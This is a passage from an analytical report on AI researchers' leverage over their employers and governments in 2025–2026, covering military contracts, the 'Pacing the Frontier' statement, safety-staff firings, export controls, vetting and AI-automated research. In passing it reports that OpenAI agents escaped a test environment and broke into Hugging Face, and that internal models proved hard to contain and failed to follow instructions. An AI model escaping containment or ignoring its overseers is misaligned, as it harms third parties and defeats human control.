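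Other conditions favour the organisers. Employees Steinhorn interviewed said that DeepMind's human resources staff worry about people leaving and that the company has had no layoffs in years, though these employees support the union and so have reason to stress their own importance. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that another union, Prospect, will be able to recruit at Google's British offices under a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces.

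### Who depended on whom

The Pentagon depended on its suppliers, which depended on their researchers, so staff could influence the military only by changing what their employers did.

| | Anthropic against the Pentagon | Google's staff against Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who was needed? | Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon was already using | Probably a few senior researchers; most signers were easier to replace |
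| For what were they needed? | Supplying and updating Claude | Building future Gemini models; Google could sell the Pentagon the models it already had |
| Who could replace them? | OpenAI, Google, xAI and other suppliers | Colleagues and recruits from rivals; nobody organised a walkout to test how long this would take |
| What did they get? | It kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon's business | No binding limits on military use; perhaps a delay |

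The Pentagon's order to remove Claude allowed up to 180 days, which gives a rough idea of how long officials thought replacing it would take. They had a second supplier before they formally designated Anthropic a risk.

The February letter helped with only part of this problem. Employees at Google and OpenAI learned that people at the other company agreed with them. But executives decided whether to sign the contracts, and they still had reason to sign if they expected another company to do so. If Google had refused, it would have lost the business, and the military could still have gotten a capable model elsewhere.

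Suppose the campaigns had given each of the six companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms an 80% chance of refusing. If the companies had decided independently, the chance of all six refusing would have been 0.8^6, or about 26%. The actual odds were worse because the companies could see what happened to Anthropic. Turner warned Google's lawyers that the government could threaten Google in the same way if nobody resisted. But the threat also gave Google a reason to give in, since it had many government contracts and was fighting antitrust cases.

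Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his contract terms and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He thinks Google could still have refused a deal, and that an earlier show of independence might have led to a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a coalition was probably the campaign's best chance, but that chance ended when OpenAI signed, one day after the first signature counts appeared.

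The employees also never threatened Google with consequences if it refused their demands. They signed letters and a legal brief, and a few resigned separately, mostly after Google had signed the contract. A company that expects to lose three people has little reason to give up a government contract. If the researchers preparing the next Gemini model had jointly promised to stop work, Pichai would have had to weigh a delay to the model against angering the administration, and nobody knows which he would have chosen.

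### What the campaigns may have changed

Google signed two months after OpenAI. The researchers' brief probably contributed to the delay, since it made some officials doubt that Google was reliable. Officials were also still worried about the 2018 protest by Google's staff over Maven, which is unusual evidence that a protest can affect a government years later. But the delay came partly from the Pentagon's caution, not from a decision by Google to hold out, and other companies were supplying models in the meantime.

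The case that staff pressure affected contract terms is weaker. OpenAI presented its agreement as protecting the two limits that the letter's signers had demanded, so its executives evidently thought those limits mattered to some audience. They may have been thinking of staff, customers or the comparison with Anthropic. Google signed later, after a larger protest, and on Turner's reading accepted weaker terms. If staff pressure had mainly determined the wording, Google's terms should have been at least as strict as OpenAI's.

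Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. Turner took this as a sign that the company sometimes enforces its standards, but he objected that reviewers cannot judge uses they never learn about. Classified systems make this a problem even for a company with strict terms. Turner noted that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

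### Should employees or companies decide?

Many people think decisions about the military use of AI belong to elected governments, which is much the same answer Konrad Adenauer gave the Göttingen physicists in 1957. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not Amodei or a research scientist in London. A military that plans an operation around a model also needs to know that the model will work. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a commentary that supports the Pentagon, summarises the ruling as holding that the department need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

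This argument is stronger against a supplier that might secretly change its product or switch it off during a war than against one that states its limits before signing. The Pentagon could decline Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, so the company's refusal did not give it a veto over military policy. Democratic authority to choose weapons also does not obviously include authority to punish a company for declining to sell or for criticising the choice. The California judge ruled against the Pentagon on the question of punishment for criticism.

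Opponents of "any lawful use" add that the law is out of date. Turner points out that legislators wrote surveillance laws before AI could analyse huge amounts of data about ordinary people, so the government can legally do things that Congress never considered. The democratic argument would be stronger if Congress had debated and allowed those uses. Some members of Congress publicly urged the administration to end its fight with Anthropic, but that did not change the law.

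Employees could ask their companies to support such legislation, and Turner thinks Google should have lobbied for legal safeguards even after it signed. A law against fully autonomous killing or AI-assisted mass surveillance would apply to the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, so a company that refused these uses would no longer lose business to competitors that allowed them. But passing one would require a majority in Congress, which a few hundred researchers cannot obtain by withholding their work.

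## Staff campaigns over the pace of AI development, 2026

The other large staff campaign of 2026 concerned how fast companies develop AI. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of competing companies published a statement asking the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

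### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) raised concerns about the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do the coding, experiments and design work needed to make new AI systems. Leading companies believed they might be close to it. If automation greatly sped up progress, people might be unable to understand or control the results. Society might then need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

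They did not describe these tools. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies wanted a neutral way to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold everyone to the same rules. Some experts had something like nuclear arms control in mind.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not say what would justify a slowdown. They proposed no law, set no deadline and did not threaten to stop work.

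This allowed people who disagreed with one another to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that companies and countries had to slow down together to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought a careless attempt to slow down could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a plan to an improvised reaction.

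Nate Soares of MIRI, a nonprofit that warns AI could wipe out humanity, called the statement "softpedaling". He complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean anything from current security breaches to human extinction. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes Soares at length but defends the vague wording as necessary to get so many important people to sign.

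### Who signed

The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signers on the first day, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The total passed 1,200 the next day. It had reached 1,386 by 10 November, according to Pielemeier (2026) in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, so more than four fifths of the signers joined on the first day.

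thezvi also quotes a count by Andrew Trask from that evening, which compares the signers with the number of staff listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 (Google DeepMind) | 1.9% |

Most of the other signers worked at Meta. The shares are rough estimates. LinkedIn's headcount for OpenAI is more than twice the about 4,500 employees shown on an organisation chart from the same month, and using the chart's figure would put OpenAI's share near 8%. Google's signers included people outside DeepMind, so DeepMind's share was lower than 1.9%.

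The best-known signers were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and the start-up Thinking Machines. Some less famous signers would probably be harder to replace quickly. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, and the OpenAI signers included technical leads for pretraining systems and pretraining data. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. If such people had stopped work together, they could have delayed the next models, but signing did not commit them to anything.

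### Staff pressure or company policy?

Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement on the day it appeared, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before its staff signed, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The statement was therefore at least partly company policy at these two companies.

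It was probably also what many of the staff believed. In its endorsement, OpenAI said only that the world might need to pace AI at some point. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, wrote that people might urgently want an international slowdown soon, or even an indefinite ban. Another 253 first-day signers worked at Google and Meta, which Stan does not list among the companies that endorsed the statement.

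The employer's approval must have made signing easier. The first day's list included 330 people from OpenAI, roughly eight times as many as had signed the February letter on military AI by the evening of the 26th. But the Hugging Face breach may also have made the pace of development a more common worry than military contracts.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the signers' request, so staff and executives were lobbying the government together. The statement is therefore poor evidence of staff leverage over employers.

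### What the government did

The Trump administration was already intervening in the release of new models. In the two months before the statement, export controls had taken two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In August the government and the companies were working out a new process for advanced AI, but many details were confidential, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.

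In late September President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Days later, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary safety pledge after meeting Trump at the White House. He called the pledge "morally binding", according to *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026).

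In October, congressional Democrats were still pressing the White House about its unpublished AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's center for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

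The published steps do not include the international effort the signers requested, though the secret framework might include some preparation for it. The September pledge relied on companies to restrain themselves, which the signers had said competition would make difficult.

The atomic scientists' lobby of 1945 and 1946 also relied on persuasion, and it claimed a similar number of supporters, more than 1,500. But it was fighting a specific bill and soon had a senator offering an alternative, so Congress could act on what the scientists wanted. The signers of 2026 offered no bill. Officials who ignore an open letter risk some bad publicity, whereas a refusal to work delays the next model even if nobody accepts the reasons for it. The simple formula for leverage gives an expected pressure of zero when signers don't threaten to stop work, however hard they are to replace.

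A letter can still make a later refusal easier to organise. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that people in the United States and China, and at the various companies, could coordinate once they knew the others also wanted to slow down. The anonymous signers added to the total, but their colleagues could not tell whom to approach.

### Can a company slow down alone?

Critics suspect AI companies of seeking rules that would favour them. A limit on frontier development could preserve the leaders' advantage, and large companies can more easily afford to comply with complicated rules. Developers of open models are most at risk. Four days before the statement, Nvidia and other technology companies urged officials not to ban such models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

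Some signers shared the concern. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI wrote that he firmly opposed regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put a few people in control of AI.

In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) instead accuses effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, of running a planned campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. Nonprofits did help organise the July statement, but that does not show that the signers were insincere or mistaken.

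In September David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026) covered the question under the title *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. The signers answer that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two companies would each gain 8 points if both slowed down and 5 if both raced. If only one raced, it would gain 10 and the other 2. Racing is better for each company whatever the other does, since 10 is more than 8 and 5 is more than 2. Yet both would gain more if they both slowed down than if they both raced.

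Companies have slowed down alone for short periods. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and two months later the company shelved a new model. The signers' argument is stronger for a long slowdown, which would give rivals time to take customers and staff. Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to slow down by itself, but an agreement between competitors could break antitrust law, an obstacle that signers at both Google and OpenAI mentioned.

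### Researchers' influence inside the companies

In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the leading companies of "gaming with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models. Several of his colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns but stayed at the company.

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that by 14 September Amodei had published an essay urging companies to slow frontier development, and other major developers had backed him. Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing, but it probably did not change Amodei's mind, because he had signed the July statement and his company had taken a similar position in June.

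In October Curi said a small group of researchers had nearly as much influence on the debate over AI regulation as Altman or Amodei. The clearest example came when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI group that some researchers had openly criticised, a concession that cost the company nothing.

OpenAI had also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company away from resisting regulation. A company spokesperson said its positions depended mainly on what it saw in its own technology. Executives also faced a growing political backlash and expected some regulation whatever they did, so they had reason to try to shape it.

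An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If executives believe this, researchers can influence policy without threatening to leave. But employees have reason to overstate their influence, and so does anyone in Washington who wants to blame them for a failed negotiation. One source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

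### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

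The three gave different accounts of why they had lost their jobs:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job.
- Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.
- Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

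In a joint letter on 8 October, the signatories denied leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They urged the company to keep its models easy to monitor and to honour its promise to place outside auditors inside the organisation.

OpenAI said it had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not publish details of the violations. The Straits Times reported that they included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, but OpenAI's statement to Forlini did not link the dismissals to METR.

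Without the details, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. All three had criticised the industry in public for weeks while keeping their jobs. On 11 September Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This fits OpenAI's claim that it did not punish them for speaking out, but it does not settle whether it punished them for cooperating too closely with METR.

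Safety researchers also have a weaker bargaining position than the people who train models. A company that loses a pretraining lead may have to delay its next model, but losing someone who checks models for dangerous behaviour causes a delay only if the company will not release a model unchecked. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. In mid-November, however, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of four outside groups working inside the company.

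### The shelved model

Days before the dismissals, OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Straits Times, the company considered the model unreliable and found that it often did not follow instructions. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety and a signer of *Pacing the Frontier*, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

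The test results best explain the decision. A model that ignores instructions is a poor product and possibly dangerous, so executives had commercial reasons to hold it back even if no staff objected. Researchers ran the tests and presumably argued over the standards, but that is influence through expert advice. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened to leave if OpenAI released the model.

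Regulators may have made the company more cautious. On 30 September the Washington Post reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawsuits came too late to affect the decision. California did not sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack until 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported. By then OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the interruption lasted only weeks.

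### Fears about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only.

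OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. If either company does so, it will be hard to tell how much the staff influenced the decision, because executives have seen the same test results as the staff.

Employees who want training to stop could refuse to work on it, and a few dozen at each company might be enough to delay the next large model. But employees may believe a model is unsafe to release without being willing to lose their jobs over it. Researchers who agree that a model should not be released could also keep training its successor rather than refuse to work.

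## Government controls on AI researchers, 2025 to 2026

A bomb designer who lost his security clearance could no longer design bombs, because the government controlled all the work. Researchers at AI companies don't need a clearance for most of their work. But in June 2026 the US government used a single letter to cut off one company's foreign staff from the company's newest models. The US government has also offered to help companies vet their employees, and China has reportedly restricted some AI researchers' travel.

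### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released the model Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It planned to offer Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for cybersecurity work. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for every customer.

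Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

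Export law can reach people who never leave California because of its "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defense contractors and chip makers have worked with the rule for decades. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for applying it to Anthropic:

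- A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- A regulation lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

Mayer Brown considers this use of both powers unprecedented. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department lacked it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to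 overturn the directive.

A second letter, on 26 June, let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew all the controls, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Foreign staff had therefore lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days.

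In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic's technical staff had met officials almost daily. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown took part in the talks while chief executive Dario Amodei kept his distance, which reduced friction. Anthropic got the controls lifted by giving officials information and promises, and there is no public sign that any researcher threatened to stop work.

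The government did not publish the order or explain why it had chosen Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that officials were targeting the company, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk. Hostility to Anthropic may have played a part, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the administration also made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month.

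### How many researchers a ban could reach

About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023, according to a CSET estimate cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The share who are foreign nationals is lower, because some have become citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. Export rules also normally treat permanent residents like citizens. The companies don't publish their own figures.

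This report's middle estimate, given earlier, is that Anthropic has 48 researchers whose loss would delay a model. If 70% of them are foreign-born or foreign-educated, and we assume that half of those count as foreign under export law, a ban would exclude roughly 17 people (48 × 0.7 × 0.5). A specialist team of four would lose one or two members on average, so a ban would harm the company in much the same way as a partial walkout.

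According to Just Security, The Information reported that before June officials had discussed barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order. If so, the researchers' scarcity probably protected them, although their employers did the bargaining.

The administration also softened its public position on foreign talent. Its 2025 National Security Strategy had said that global talent "undercuts American workers". In August 2026, a new science strategy promised to attract and retain such talent in fields critical to national security (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*).

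### Espionage and company security

Theft of AI technology is a real risk. According to the Justice Department, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in a conference room. Nine days later, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, in a case that is still open. According to the Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), a camera installed after the discovery filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

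Prosecutors charged Alfozan with trying to intercept conversations. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued against bail by citing his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Contact alone does not show that he was working for a government. He was out on bond by 25 November, and his lawyer looked forward to defending the case, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

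Another case that autumn involved a chief executive, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who told its board about a relationship with a businesswoman. The New York Times reported that US intelligence had concluded she was gathering information for Beijing, according to PBS News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026). China called the claims a smear.

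AI companies have responded by hiring people from intelligence agencies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation:

- OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and a former FBI official has run its corporate security since August 2025. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.
- Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. In its stock market filing, it warned that people were applying for jobs under false identities and that foreign states might put pressure on employees.
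- Meta keeps its leading AI researchers in a building that other employees cannot enter.

Military investigators say they help companies guard against spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*).

### Proposals for vetting

A presidential memorandum in early June told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their best models. One form of help it listed was vetting staff. Just Security's article on foreign talent proposes that companies run the checks themselves and make them stricter for people with more sensitive access:

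1. For most employees, the company would check only their immigration status and whether their names appear on government restriction lists.
2. For people who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities, it would also review travel, contacts and financial ties in countries of concern.
3. For the few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards, it would add a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks, borrowing from the government's clearance guidelines.

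Other proposals would give the government a larger role. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that security at frontier companies should be a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

| | Who decides? | On what grounds? | What can a rejected person do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | A government agency | Loyalty, foreign ties, finances and conduct | Answer written charges and appeal within the government |
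| Checks run by a company | The employer | Foreign ties and the sensitivity of the job, under the company's own rules | Complain to the employer or sue under employment law |
| Government requirements for companies | Officials would set the standard; companies or agencies could apply it | Whatever the standard lists | No procedure exists yet |
| Export licence | The Commerce Department, when the company applies | Nationality, career history and the risk of diversion | Rely on the company, as the applicant, to appeal |

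A researcher who fails one company's check can still apply to another, but may learn less about why they failed than someone refused a security clearance. In California, a company that hires an outside investigator must tell the employee about the inquiry, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see such assessments.

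Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. This would protect intelligence sources. But an employee could lose access on evidence that neither he nor his employer had seen, whereas even the Atomic Energy Commission gave people written charges to answer.

### Has anyone lost access for their opinions?

No AI researcher is publicly known to have lost access to models or research because a government objected to their opinions. The June directive excluded people by nationality, regardless of their opinions. OpenAI, not the government, dismissed the three safety researchers in October, and the reasons are in dispute. An exclusion over opinions could still stay hidden, because the Commerce Department does not publish letters like the one it sent Anthropic, and a company can reject an applicant without giving the real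 reason.

Vetting could affect dissenters even if nobody designed it to. A researcher who wants the United States and China to slow AI development together has good reason to talk regularly with Chinese colleagues, and a review of foreign contacts would pick that up. Officials or managers might ignore the contacts until the researcher became a nuisance. Similarly, Oppenheimer lost his clearance over old Communist ties only after he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Staff who watch for spies may also suspect theft when a researcher is collecting evidence for a regulator.

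Foreign researchers are the most exposed because the government also controls their visas. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked the visas of some foreign students over pro-Palestinian activism. The government could use the same power against a foreign AI researcher who criticises it, although those students were not targeted for their views on AI.

Under the China Initiative, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to Marine Corps Times. The newspaper also reports fears that automated vetting could repeat such mistakes by misreading when research partnerships took place and what they involved.

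Refusing all vetting would also be risky. A foreign government that stole a leading model would not be bound by its developer's promises about safety or military use. Checks based on a person's access and conduct are fairer than a ban based on nationality, and would exclude fewer people. They would threaten dissent less if rejected employees could see the reasons and appeal to someone outside the company. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the administration's framework for frontier models was still secret in October. The public therefore cannot tell whether it deals with staff.

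### China's reported travel limits

China's controls seem aimed at keeping AI experts in the country. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared the travelers might reveal secrets, or that American authorities might detain them as a bargaining chip. Soon afterwards The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

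These reports relied mostly on unnamed sources, and China has published no general travel ban on AI researchers. The first described advice rather than a prohibition. The second did not establish that the state had ordered DeepSeek to collect passports, and the third concerned a disputed sale. Together they make it likely that China restricts some important people, but they don't show how many researchers the restrictions affect or what happens to those who refuse to comply.

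Travel limits weaken researchers' leverage by making it harder to leave the country. The Soviet Union used this kind of control in 1934, when it kept Pyotr Kapitsa from leaving. Chinese researchers have more choice of employer than Kapitsa did because they can still move between domestic companies, which helps them in a dispute with a company but not with the government.

### The price of restricting people

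A government that excludes scientists may lose them to a rival. In 1950 the United States revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech, over alleged Communist ties. It then kept him from leaving the country until 1955, when he went to China. There he led the development of the country's first missiles.

Which countries would benefit today would depend on how widely the restrictions applied. If the government had kept its controls on Anthropic alone, the company's foreign researchers could have moved to OpenAI or Google, and the United States would have lost little. A ban at every American company would leave them with worse choices. Some could work for foreign companies or for American companies' overseas offices, though those offices might face limits too. Others would probably go to China, which Just Security calls the main alternative destination and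 which recruits foreign researchers through state programs.

The Carnegie study of conference authors suggests that Chinese researchers who left the United States would find many former classmates already working in China. Just Security instead reports that 72% of China-educated AI researchers are at American institutions, but Carnegie's figures are more recent and cover a clearly defined group.

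American citizens at the restricted companies would also gain leverage. With fewer colleagues allowed to use the newest models, each remaining expert would be harder to replace, and a threat to stop work would be more effective. A government that excluded foreign researchers to gain control over AI development could therefore become more dependent on those who remained.

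## What happens to leverage when AI does the research

An American company that lost its foreign researchers would depend more on those who stayed, unless AI could do the missing researchers' work. AI companies already use their own models to help build the next ones. If AI takes over enough of that work, researchers could lose their leverage even if they are united and willing to leave.

### How much of the work AI already does

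By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measured the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI.

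People often misjudge how much AI speeds them up, as METR (2026) pointed out in its May review of an earlier Anthropic survey. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and wording.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories.
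2. Claude investigated how much of each kind of task AI was doing.
3. A separate copy of Claude rated the result on a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Waldvogel (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work* that "leading" meant people only supervised and gave general direction. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but none of it ran without people. Because Anthropic's own product did the rating, the trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

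The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data on models, staff and compute and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

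Eight times as much code had therefore produced perhaps twice the progress. We would expect this gap if writing code is only part of the job. In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), Toner, Beers and colleagues report on a July 2025 workshop that CSET held for experts from AI companies, government and universities. They distinguish research engineers, who write code, fix bugs and keep experiments running, from research scientists, who think of hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results. At the time of the workshop, AI was most useful for the engineering.

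OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026. That month, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said GPT-6 Astra was the intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space.

### What people still do

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October the best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, but none of the six models tested did any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch AI does not train large models, but choosing ideas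 and judging results also matter in research on training them.

Choosing problems is still mostly up to people. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents investigated whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

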